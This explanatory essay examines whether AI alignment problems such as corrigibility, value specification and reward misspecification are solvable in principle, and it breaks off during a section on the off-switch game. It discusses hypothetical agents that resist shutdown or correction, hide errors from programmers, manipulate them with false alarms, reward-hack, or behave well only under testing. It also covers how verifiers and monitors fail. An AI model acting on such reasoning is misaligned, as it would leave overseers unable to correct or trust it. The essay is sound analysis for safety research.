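# Are the Foundational Problems of AI Alignment Solvable in Principle?

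## What are the open problems, and what does "solvable in principle" mean?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern, which is older than the name, to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. Three of the field's problems have stayed open for more than a decade. Corrigibility is the problem of getting a system to accept correction and shutdown. Value specification is the problem of telling it what people want. Reward misspecification occurs when the signal used to train it differs from what people want. Some researchers argue that nobody can solve these problems, others call them hard but solvable, and still others think they are badly posed.

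In the alignment debate, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Reward is a number that designers attach to behaviour during training, which adjusts the policy towards behaviour that scores well. An expected-utility maximiser, a concept from the mathematical theory of rational choice, gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. For example, if a delivery robot gives an on-time parcel a utility of 10 and a late one 0, a road that is fast enough nine times in ten has an expected utility of 9. The robot chooses it over a road that is fast enough eight times in ten, which has an expected utility of 8.

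### The three problems

A corrigible AI system lets its operators correct, change or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. For example, a corrigible self-driving car stops when a passenger tells it to and lets a mechanic alter its software afterwards, whereas an incorrigible car might disable the stop command because stopping delays its arrival. Corrigibility is only part of safety, because obeying an order can be dangerous. Yampolskiy (2022) points out in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that a car that obeys the order to stop at once may stop in the middle of a highway.

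The standard definition comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, who set four minimum conditions:

1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
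4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or shut down the system as it modifies itself or builds new agents, so any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

A car that always stops on command but talks its owner out of giving the command breaks the rule on manipulation. So does a program that obeys every order but hides its faults.

Soares and colleagues formalized the part of corrigibility that concerns shutdown, known as the shutdown problem. The task is to write a utility function under which the agent shuts down when someone presses a button, has no incentive to prevent the press, has no incentive to cause it, builds only successors that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues the goal its programmers gave it. They knew of no function that met all five demands. The difficulty arises only when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the button or influencing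 the people who might press it.

Corrigibility can refer to a system's conduct or to its incentives, and the difference matters later. The four conditions mostly describe conduct, but Soares and colleagues also want the system to have no incentive to misbehave, because they think it dangerous to run a system that searches for ways around its programmers, even if the search is bound to fail. Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, defines a corrigible agent as one with no preference or instrumental pressure to interfere with its operators. A machine that behaved perfectly throughout its working life, while guards blocked everything it had reason to try, would pass a test of conduct but would not meet Arbital's definition.

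Value specification means conveying to a machine what people want, completely enough for it to act on. A householder who leaves a house-sitter the note "keep the place tidy" relies on the sitter to know, without being told, that the letters on the desk should stay. Soares and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which programmers direct an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, assuming that they themselves can express dissatisfaction if it does anything alarming. Such an agent would have reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and to resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

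Reward misspecification means training or directing a system with a reward that differs from what its designers want. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) mentions an agent whose designers want it to complete a game but reward it for its score. The agent may find an unwanted trick that earns far more points than finishing the game. Finishing is the true reward, the measure the designers care about, and the score is the proxy reward, the measurable stand-in. Reward hacking is scoring higher on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward. The designers in this example knew what they wanted and could have stated it simply, but they still trained the agent on something else.

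Even with a correct reward, a trained model might not pursue the objective its designers trained it on. Melo and colleagues use "outer alignment" for the choice of the right objective and "inner alignment" for the question of whether the model implements it. A model could match the objective throughout training and then follow a different one in use.

The problems are connected. Soares and colleagues want corrigible systems because programmers are unlikely to specify complex goals correctly on the first try. A complete solution to value specification would make corrigibility less urgent, and a corrigible system would make many errors in the values or the reward survivable.

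### Five claims in one phrase

People who say that alignment is solvable tend to say so briefly, without elaborating. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an otherwise pessimistic forum post about the state of the research, calls the alignment of superhuman systems "a solvable problem" without explaining the phrase. A participant in an online discussion asked people who make such claims to define their terms. One reply took "possible in principle" to mean that a solution exists among the mathematical possibilities, whether or not humans can find it. Another required only that some logically possible world contain a solution, and accepted the odd consequence that people in the actual world might be unable to reach it, for example because it depended on Abraham Lincoln surviving 1865. The questioner had a much more practical standard in mind, which was enough control over a system's components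 to guarantee a high minimum probability that the system does not cause human extinction.

These are answers to different questions. At least five claims can stand behind the phrase:

1. Existence: a well-behaved system could exist.
2. Procedure: a general method could build such a system, or recognise one.
3. Feasibility: that method could run on the time, memory and money that people can supply.
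4. Present methods: the ways in which developers now train AI could reach such a system.
5. Timing: people could reach it before they need it.

If no safe system of a given kind can exist, all the other claims are false too, at least for that kind of system. The other claims depend less on one another. A team might build one safe system by a method that works for nothing else, even if there is no general procedure, and new training methods might arrive in time even if the present ones fail.

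Many of the impossibility theorems concern procedures for recognising safe systems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines an alignment property as the set of input-output functions that count as safe. A universal alignment verifier is an algorithm that takes any program and decides whether the function it computes belongs to that set. Melo and colleagues prove that this question is undecidable, meaning that no such algorithm exists, provided that some functions have the property and some lack it.

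The same paper then describes how to build systems that have the property. It starts with a model that always finishes its computation and adds a second program, a judge, that checks each output. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a dummy answer that the judge is known to accept, so everything the combined system emits passes. The system runs more slowly and may be less useful, but it is provably aligned in the judge's sense, and the theorem about arbitrary programs doesn't rule this out. The weak point is the judge, because someone has to write a program that captures what people want, which is again the problem of value specification.

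A problem can have a correct procedure that is impractical to run. Melo and colleagues point out that a network with a fixed input of L bits has 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs, so a checker could in theory try them all. But for an input of a hundred characters, at eight bits each, there are 2<sup>800</sup> cases, a number with 241 digits, and no computer will ever finish checking them.

Some papers dispute several claims at once. *The Alignment Trap* (2025), a preprint, argues that alignment through machine learning rests on a logical contradiction, and that safety guarantees for highly capable systems are unreachable, unverifiable and unlearnable. These barriers need separate treatment. Training might produce a good system even if nobody can check it, and engineers might build safety in even if no amount of data can teach it. The preprint also recommends limiting the expressive power of AI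 until verification becomes feasible, which presupposes that people can build and check some safe systems.

When the problems get solved depends on effort and politics as much as on mathematics. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike: "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved." The article also reports researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety work could bring the existential risk from misaligned AI down to 7%. That estimate is about what people will do, so no theorem about programs could confirm or refute it.

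### Exact, approximate and proven solutions

Like "solvable", "solved" can mean different things. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent agents (systems vastly better than humans at thinking tasks), avoid losing control to them, and can safely use their main beneficial abilities. People could instead handle the problem by building such agents and safely using them only for limited work, or avoid it by never building them. His definition of "solved" does not require safety at every level of capability, up to the most powerful agents anyone could build. It also does not require that safe development keep pace with extremely incautious rivals, that the safety be permanent, or that the AI's motives be close to perfect.

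Much of the disagreement arises because people apply different standards for a solution. When Großmann calls alignment unsolvable, he means that no one can reliably guarantee it across open-ended conditions of use. He grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. He also objects to the idea of solving alignment once and for all. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* similarly compares this hope to expecting a single paper on how to achieve permanent marital bliss. Carlsmith's definition requires neither permanence nor a general guarantee, so a solution in Carlsmith's sense could still be within reach even if Großmann is right about guarantees.

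One open question is whether an approximate solution would be enough. Yampolskiy says it would not be where extinction is at stake, because the best available result is safer AI and, in his view, there is no such thing as partial safety at that level of risk. Großmann accepts that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but warns that rare failures accumulate with use and can spread when systems copy themselves or interact. He is right that they accumulate, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail a hundred times a day if people use it a hundred million times a day. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much harm one failure can do, which could range from a rude reply to a risk of irreversible disaster. Corrigibility is therefore important to anyone who hopes to rely on an approximate solution, because it is meant to keep errors reversible.

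There is also a mathematical case against near misses. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models designers who can enforce strong alignment guarantees on a proxy for what they value, and finds that catastrophic outcomes remain possible for a wide class of tests and environments. The paper allows for an optimistic reading, on which it shows that catastrophic proxies exist but not that they are likely. Their existence matters for a guarantee, which has to exclude every bad case. But a bet on approximate safety depends on whether bad cases are rare and hard for optimisation to find, and an existence proof doesn't settle that.

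A system can also be safe without anyone being able to prove it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* treats a program as unsafe if it commits a single violation on any input. Tests can therefore reveal that a program is unsafe, but they can never show that a program accepting unlimited inputs is safe, because an untested input might cause a violation. Proof may still be possible for particular programs. Yampolskiy himself gives the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which people can verify line by line and control completely.

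### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy complains that safety research assumes the control problem is solvable, which nobody has established. He writes that computer scientists normally show that a problem isn't unsolvable before investing in it. He knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that humanity can remain safely in control of an intelligence superior to its own. He then claims to show that it can't in the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. This seems hard to reconcile with his statement in the same paper that the problem's status is not currently known with any degree of confidence, though he may mean the state of the field before his own analysis.

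Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper, argued in his 2008 essay *On Doing the Impossible* that "impossible" can mean either a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms or just "I can’t see any way to do that." People who understand gears can prove that no arrangement of them yields a perpetual motion machine, but when people who are confused about a subject see no path to a solution, that reflects their confusion. Quanta Magazine's *When Math Gets Impossibly Hard* adds that a mathematical impossibility starts from unambiguous assumptions, which discussions of AI control often lack. Yampolskiy collects more than thirty definitions of the control problem and its relatives before offering his own, and no theorem can use "safely in control" as a premise until someone defines it precisely. The same vagueness prevents the solvability proof he asks for.

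His demand is also stronger than it sounds. People usually prove that a thing can exist by producing one or giving a recipe for one, so asking researchers to first show that a safe system is possible comes close to asking them to first build it. The demand is fairer when the claim is about a general procedure, because the theory of computation can sometimes show that no such procedure exists before anyone spends money looking for it, as it did for the universal verifier.

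Yudkowsky answers, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. He is right, and this puts the burden of proof on anyone who says the problems can never be solved, but it gives no reason to think they can be. In *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he judges that friendly AI, his name for AI that is reliably good for people, is not truly impossible, but says he does not know how to guess whether it is humanly impossible. Neither side has proved its claim. How much to spend on research and whether to build advanced AI are separate questions.

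People who think alignment is solvable often cite humans as an example instead of offering a proof. They argue that humans are generally intelligent and manage to align with one another. Yudkowsky argues more narrowly that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible mind, including human minds, and some humans are nice and wish they were nicer. The example works against that claim because it shows that general intelligence and decency can coexist. It works less well against Yampolskiy, who writes about a self-improving superintelligence. Humans live among rough equals and are restrained by laws and neighbours, so the example doesn't show how a person would behave with vastly more power than everyone else.

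For corrigibility, the human case may even be counterevidence. A thoroughly decent person would resist being killed, and would probably resist having someone else rewrite their values, so being decent doesn't guarantee meeting the 2015 conditions. Humans also don't show us a procedure for producing decency. Parents and schools can influence character but can't specify it, and they regularly fail.

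The other familiar argument is that engineers have done things that once looked impossible. Yudkowsky lists heavier-than-air flight, useful energy from nuclear reactions and the journey to the Moon. His list leaves out things that looked impossible and were, such as perpetual motion machines, but it does show that failing to see how to do something is weak evidence that it can't be done. Yudkowsky's more useful point, in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, is that someone who can state exactly why a thing is impossible is often close to a solution. An impossibility theorem has assumptions, and a designer may be able to do without one of them. Melo and colleagues did this by building their own programs instead of trying to check arbitrary ones.

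## Does the undecidability of program behaviour rule out safe AI?

The best-known impossibility arguments about AI come from the theory of computation. They start from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually finish on a given input or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input.

To prove this by contradiction, suppose such an algorithm, H, exists. A programmer could then write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would finish when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H returns "finishes" and stopping if H returns "runs forever". When D is given its own text, its behaviour contradicts H's output, so H is wrong about D. Running a program instead of analysing it doesn't help, because a program that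 is still running after a year might stop tomorrow.

Henry Rice generalised the result in 1953. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, not on how the code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for all programs. For example, no checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever outputs a certain password, though a checker can decide whether a program is under a thousand lines long, because that is a fact about the text.

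### From halting to harm

To apply this to AI, suppose that someone had a universal safety checker, which takes any agent and answers correctly whether it will ever do harm. The checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program P.
2. Build an agent that runs P internally and does nothing else. If P finishes, the agent carries out one harmful action.
3. Ask the checker whether this agent will ever do harm. "Yes" means that P halts, and "no" means that P runs for ever.

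The halting problem is unsolvable, so nobody can build the checker. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves a version of this result in which the harmful action is any breach of corrigibility, and the checker must decide whether an agent has any chance above zero of ever committing one. The proof assumes that the agent can run any program for an unlimited time and that the checker must be right about every agent. Nayebi is mainly concerned with agents whose values an attacker has overwritten, so the checker can't assume anything about the code.

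According to Nayebi's extension of the result, no scalable oversight scheme can certify safety over an unlimited time. In these schemes, AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, for instance by debating each other in front of a human judge. The proof gives the agents under inspection the same tools as the inspectors, so it doesn't cover an inspector with strictly more powerful tools. This exception matters little in practice, because any tool people could build would presumably be another program, and the original theorem already covers programs.

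In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a 2016 preprint of an article published in a journal in 2021, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use computability theory to argue against the hope of confining a dangerous AI. They assume that a superintelligence would contain a program that includes every program a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) can run, on input possibly as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating that program, which they call infeasible in theory and in practice.

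This assumption covers far more than superintelligence. An ordinary laptop is also a universal machine, apart from its limited memory, and people can contain it by unplugging the network cable, without predicting what it would have computed. Whether this would work on a superintelligence is a serious question, since it might persuade someone to plug the cable back in. But the answer depends on people and security engineering, and computability theory has little to add.

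*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies Rice's theorem directly to alignment. It represents alignment as a score from 0 to 1 that depends only on a system's outputs, and counts a system as aligned if its score is close enough to 1. The property is non-trivial because, in the proof, a system that always outputs 1 is aligned and one that always outputs 0 is not. Alignment is therefore undecidable for any architecture that can simulate arbitrary computation. Some idealised versions of the transformer, the neural-network design behind large language models, can do this. But Agarwal accepts that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, which have finite numerical precision and can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that saves notes to outside files comes closer to the idealised machine, though its disk is finite too.

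### What the theorems leave open

All of these proofs show that every checker fails on some program. They don't rule out checking other programs successfully, or building a particular system together with a proof that it is safe.

Take a hospital pump that delivers a painkiller. Once an hour, its software passes the patient's readings to a subprogram that recommends a dose. Nobody understands the subprogram, which could be a neural network or any other code. The software lets it run for at most a million steps in a sealed-off part of the memory. If the subprogram hasn't finished by then, the pump delivers nothing that hour. If it has, the pump delivers the recommended dose or 5 millilitres, whichever is smaller.

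This pump never delivers more than 5 millilitres an hour. The proof takes two lines and relies only on the few instructions around the subprogram. Someone could try to repeat the halting trick by putting P in the subprogram and having it recommend a lethal dose if P finishes. The software would either cut P off after a million steps or cap the dose, so the limit holds whether or not P halts.

But the proof covers only what the engineers wrote down. A bad subprogram could still give 5 millilitres every hour to a patient who needs only 1, or nothing to a patient in severe pain. Stating what is best for the patient remains a problem of value specification.

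The step limit also matters, because always halting would not by itself make a system's safety checkable. Melo and colleagues, who proposed combining a model with a judge, want AI systems to be designed so that they always halt. A program could take a number n, run P for n steps, do harm if P has finished by then, and otherwise stop. This program halts on every input, but it is safe on all inputs only if P never halts, so a checker that could decide its safety would again solve the halting problem. With a fixed limit of a million steps, a checker can run P for a million steps and see whether it finishes. In Melo and colleagues' system, the safety comes from the judge, and halting only ensures that the judge has an output to check.

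Some individual programs can't be proved safe from the standard axioms of mathematics, even if they are safe. For example, someone could write a program that searches for a contradiction in those axioms and does harm if it finds one. Most mathematicians would expect it to run harmlessly for ever. But by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if the axioms are free of contradictions, they can't prove that they are. They therefore can't prove that this program is safe either, but engineers have no reason to build anything like it.

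The theorems matter most to people who can't choose the program, such as a regulator who has to rule on whatever code a company submits, or a team that recovers an agent after an attack. They can still use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and reject the program when it does. Such a checker never approves an unsafe program, but it rejects some safe ones. AI developers have some control over the program because they choose the architecture and the training data, but the training process determines the final program, and ordinary training doesn't favour programs that are easy to verify. Building a program that can be proved safe is therefore a sound response to the theorems, but it would require developers to work very differently from how they work now.

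### Problems that are decidable but very hard

Real computers have finite memory, so the more relevant obstacle for them is time. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy sort impossibility theorems into five groups by mechanism: deduction, indistinguishability, induction, trade-offs and intractability. The intractability results concern problems that a computer could solve eventually, but perhaps not within any useful time. Brcic and Yampolskiy also warn that some of the theorems have implicit assumptions that limit where they apply.

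A problem is in NP if the right evidence lets someone quickly confirm a "yes" answer, and in coNP if the right evidence lets someone quickly confirm a "no". Safety checking naturally belongs in coNP, because a single dangerous input proves that a system is unsafe. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and the hardest problems in coNP are called coNP-complete. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-hard or coNP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

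Agarwal relies on an earlier proof that checking feedforward ReLU networks, a simple and common type of neural network, is NP-complete even for simple properties over a limited range of inputs. Agarwal considers this the result relevant to deployed language models. Großmann cites a 2026 result that checking simple properties is much harder for one idealised type of transformer. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. He also concedes that none of these results makes every restricted system hard to verify.

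In *The Alignment Trap*, Jasper Yao proves that verifying that a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe only if the formula is true under every assignment of "true" and "false" to its variables. Checking whether a formula has this property is a standard coNP-complete problem. The proof assumes that the AI is flexible enough to represent such policies and that "safe" means causing no harm on any possible input.

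Yao says that the result still holds with a small tolerance for error, provided the tolerance is lower than the smallest nonzero failure rate the system could have. If inputs are m bits long and equally likely, that smallest rate is one in 2<sup>m</sup>, so a tolerance below it is the same as zero tolerance. Yao nevertheless places a tolerance of one in a billion in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The arithmetic seems to contradict this. One in a billion is below one in 2<sup>m</sup> only when m is 29 or less, and a computer can easily try all 537 million inputs of 29 bits. For longer inputs, the theorem doesn't cover a tolerance of one in a billion.

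Yao anticipates the objection that many problems with terrible worst cases are easy in practice, and replies that a capable, misaligned system would look for the edge cases itself, so every deployment becomes a worst case. This is a good reason to worry about the worst input. But coNP-completeness is about the policy whose safety is hardest to check, and developers have some influence over which policy they check. Yao's reply is stronger if the policy itself might be hostile. Yao describes a policy with a hidden trigger that depends on a secret cryptographic key, so verifying its safety would require breaking the cryptography.

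*The Alignment Trap* also makes a stronger claim, that safe policies are so rare that training will practically never find one. It argues that the robustly safe settings of a ReLU network's parameters have measure zero, as a line takes up none of the area of a sheet of paper. The proof sketch relies on a tiny change to the parameters always being able to make a safe network unsafe. That is true of a network on the edge of being unsafe, but a network with a margin of safety stays safe under small enough changes. Yao's own simulation doesn't fit the claim very well either. Of 50,000 simple policies chosen at random, 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. Safe policies were rare in that sample, but random sampling still found some, and training is a far more directed search.

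### Testing from outside and checking from inside

Agarwal also argues that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable at once. This second theorem is meant to hold even if someone finds fast methods for NP problems. A sound checker never approves a misaligned system, a complete checker never rejects an aligned one, and a tractable checker finishes in time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the system. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* uses the theory of computation to reach a similar conclusion about universal checkers.

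The argument for the second theorem is that a tractable checker can try only finitely many inputs. In Agarwal's example, a system takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with 0.06 isn't, yet they behave identically except on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A checker that tries no input in that gap must give both systems the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Any finite set of inputs leaves some gap in which two such systems could differ.

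This is correct for a checker that can only send inputs and look at outputs. But a checker that can look inside the system can simply read the threshold and compare it with 0.05. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that takes the system itself as input, and the verification software discussed in the paper reads a network's internal numbers. So the second theorem holds for outside auditors who can only query a model, as is common, but the proof doesn't cover developers with full access. Their obstacle is the NP-hardness, and without it the second theorem would not stop them.

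Agarwal also trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, to keep its output at or above 0.5 over a square region of inputs. Agarwal then tested the network with interval bound propagation, a fast and sound method that calculates a guaranteed minimum output over a whole region at once. The method certified up to 49% of the square. It was inconclusive at 64% and above, and the guaranteed minimum for the full square was only 0.0002.

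This result mostly shows how loose this particular method is, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the theorem. The 32 hidden units cut the square into at most 529 pieces, and on each piece the output is a flat surface, so it is lowest at a corner. A computer could check every corner exactly in a fraction of a second. Exact checking becomes infeasible for large networks, because the number of pieces can grow extremely fast as layers are added, and fast methods can then give only partial answers like the 49%.

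A method can meet any two of the three standards. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Interval methods are sound and fast but cover only part of the inputs. Scores from human-feedback training and benchmark tests are fast to compute and apply to any system, but a misaligned system can still score well. Agarwal suggests that anyone publishing a safety claim state which standard they gave up and what the claim still covers. This is good advice whether or not the second theorem holds in full.

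### Guarantees that come with the system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

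Rice's theorem doesn't prevent developers from proving that a particular AI system is safe, because the verifier doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. Developers can redesign a system until they find a proof, and abandon designs for which they can't. The complexity results are also less of an obstacle, because even if finding a proof takes enormous effort, checking it takes time roughly proportional to its length. Developers can therefore search for the proof and a regulator can check it. This approach fails for a system if its shortest safety proof is astronomically long.

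The main objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. The proof about the hospital pump assumes that the reservoir holds the usual drug at the usual strength. If a nurse loads a solution ten times as strong, the pump still never exceeds 5 millilitres, but the patient gets an overdose. Engineers can list most such mistakes for a pump. But a world model for an AI system that talks to millions of people would have to predict how people react to what they read, and nobody has such a model that is accurate enough to support a proof. The specification would also have to define harm in terms of that model, which brings back the problem of value specification. The approach therefore looks more promising for systems with narrow jobs and well-understood physical effects than for general-purpose assistants.

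### Checking a limited number of steps

Nayebi instead proposes limiting how far ahead the checker looks. The checker tests whether an agent could misbehave within the next H steps, where the checker chooses H, rather than whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi calls this a "decidable island" and claims that a randomised algorithm can determine this in polynomial time for any agent, with a small chance of error and with privacy protections for the company whose agent is being inspected.

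Limiting the steps does make the question decidable, but Nayebi's claim about speed is almost certainly wrong. The claim concerns agents whose probability of misbehaving within H steps is exactly zero. An agent could flip 100 coins, use them to set the 100 variables of a logical formula to true or false, and misbehave if the formula comes out true. This takes only a modest number of steps. The agent's chance of misbehaving is zero if no assignment makes the formula true, and above zero otherwise. A checker that could tell these cases apart could decide whether any given formula is unsatisfiable, which is a coNP-complete problem. If Nayebi's claim were true, fast randomised algorithms would exist for every problem in NP, which few experts believe.

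Sampling can't detect the difference. If exactly one assignment makes the formula true, the agent misbehaves once in 2<sup>100</sup> runs on average. A tester who ran it a billion times a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in three thousand of seeing this.

The proof in the July 2025 version of the paper shows where the argument goes wrong. The test runs the agent repeatedly, estimates how often it misbehaves (with some noise added for privacy), and outputs "safe" if the estimate is below one quarter. With enough runs, an agent that misbehaves 10% of the time would almost always pass. The test can separate agents that never misbehave from agents that usually do, which is much less than the claim requires.

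In the November 2025 revision, Nayebi changed the description of the work from the first implementable framework, as in the July version, to the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, a simple model of the shutdown problem. But in the version that the workshop published in February 2026, Nayebi still defines the safe agents as those with a probability of exactly zero and still claims a polynomial-time randomised test. The undecidability proof and the separate design for a corrigible agent don't rely on this claim, so the error doesn't affect them.

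Sampling can't establish that an agent's failure rate is zero, but it can put an upper limit on the rate. If an agent fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n clean runs a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand clean runs give a limit of about 0.3%, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

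These limits hold only if the runs are independent and resemble the situations in which people will use the system. An agent that recognises tests and behaves well only during them would pass any number of runs, and so would an agent that waits until step H + 1 to misbehave. The number of runs needed also rises steeply as the target gets stricter. For the one-in-a-billion standard that Yao thinks society will demand, a tester would need three billion clean runs, which would take about 35 days at a thousand runs per second. If the developers then retrained the model, the tester would have to repeat all of them.

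## Why would an agent that maximises expected utility resist shutdown?

An agent that maximises expected utility can have a reason to resist shutdown without any instinct for survival. For example, a delivery robot's utility might be the number of parcels it delivers. It will deliver 40 more parcels if it runs until evening, but none if its owner switches it off at noon. Cutting the chance of a noon shutdown from 50% to 10% raises its expected deliveries by 16, so the robot will do this if the effort means giving up fewer than 16 deliveries.

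The calculation in the parcel example comes out the same for a robot that cleans floors or looks for new medicines. The researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal makes self-preservation a useful subgoal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The general claim that very different final goals lead to the same few subgoals is called instrumental convergence.

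The argument also covers changes to an agent's goals. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises one utility function, U, and learns that its programmers meant to give it another, U\*. The agent judges the correction by U, and a future spent maximising U\* scores badly by U. Knowing about the error gives the agent no reason to let the programmers fix it, and may give it a reason to hide the mistake.

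The incentive to resist shutdown is harmless in a program that can't interfere with its off switch, such as DeepMind's game-playing MuZero. Thornley (2024) gives this example in *The shutdown problem* and adds that the argument only requires an agent to act as if it knew about the switch and wanted to reach its goal, whether or not it literally knows or wants anything.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have several goals, including respecting what people want. Staying on then helps with some goals and hurts others, so nobody can predict whether the agent will resist shutdown without knowing how it weighs them. A human catastrophe would also badly set back many goals, so an agent with such goals could have reason to accept a shutdown that prevented one. The objection is fair, because the argument for resistance shows that staying on is usually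 worth something to an agent, but how much, and whether anything outweighs it, depends on the rest of the utility function.

### Paying the agent not to care

If shutdown costs the agent utility, its designers could pay it back. Soares and colleagues proved that the wrong payment causes trouble in either direction. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for a day's work, and there is a 30% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. For 1 point's worth of lost work, the robot can distract the programmers, which cuts the chance to 10%, or alarm them, which raises it to 50%. If they press the button, the robot gets a fixed payment instead of its earnings. Its expected scores are:

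| Payment for shutdown | Do neither | Distract the programmers | Alarm the programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 13 | 10.1 | 14.5 |

If the robot's reward for being shut down is below 5.5, it distracts its programmers, and if the reward is above 12.5, it alarms them. Soares and colleagues consider the high reward potentially very dangerous, because a robot that can't press its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to get someone else to press it. The safe range shrinks as the robot loses less utility by manipulating people. If it loses none by distracting or alarming them, only a reward of exactly 10 is safe.

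Setting the compensation equal to the utility the agent would otherwise have received is called utility indifference. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with a scenario in which a guard keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI would have to deal with the explosives, the detonator or the guard before misbehaving, which might be only slightly harder for a very intelligent system. If it were indifferent to the explosion, it would have no reason to do so.

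In the general version, the payment depends on the agent's earlier action, which we can call *a*. If someone presses the button, the agent gets whatever it would have expected to earn had nobody pressed it. Its expected utility is then

P(press) × E[earnings | no press, *a*] + P(no press) × E[earnings | no press, *a*] = E[earnings | no press, *a*].

The probability of a press no longer affects the agent's expected utility, so the agent gains nothing simply by making a press more or less likely. But it now plans as if nobody will ever press the button, and Soares and colleagues found that this causes two problems.

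One problem with indifference is that the agent has no reason to maintain its shutdown button. If repairing the button would lower its utility by a tenth of a point, the agent leaves it broken, because a working button adds nothing to its utility. If helper programs without shutdown code take slightly fewer resources to build, it builds those. This breaks two of the 2015 conditions for corrigibility, which are that the agent repairs safety measures and builds only corrigible successors. For this reason, Arbital goes beyond indifference and proposes that the AI should want the switch to continue to exist. An agent can also obey a shutdown command while its helpers keep running, so *Human Control* (2023) models the decision to obey and the actual shutdown of the system, helpers included, as separate events.

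The other problem is called managing the news. Suppose an agent will find out tomorrow whether a customer has placed a large order. An order is worth 10 points, no order is worth 2, and the chances are even. If the button has nothing to do with the order, the agent expects 6 points given no press. Now suppose it can send its programmers a false alarm whenever the order fails to arrive, so that they press the button in exactly those cases. The button then goes unpressed only when the order has come, so expected earnings given no press rise to 10, and so does the payment for shutdown. The agent gains 4 points by tricking people into shutting it down half the time, even though it is supposedly indifferent to the button.

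Simpler compensating rewards also fail. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a robot that receives, on shutdown, the reward it would have expected to get from the moment it reached the button onward. This robot accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would reduce its reward at all, but it avoids the button if it can gain even a little by doing so, for instance by reusing the button's parts. Designers could instead give it exactly the reward it would get by avoiding shutdown altogether, but then it is always indifferent and its choice is undefined. If the human breaks every such tie, the robot defers whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

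### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give the agent a positive reason to keep its off switch. Their robot aims to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is, so it treats the human's use of the switch as evidence of it.

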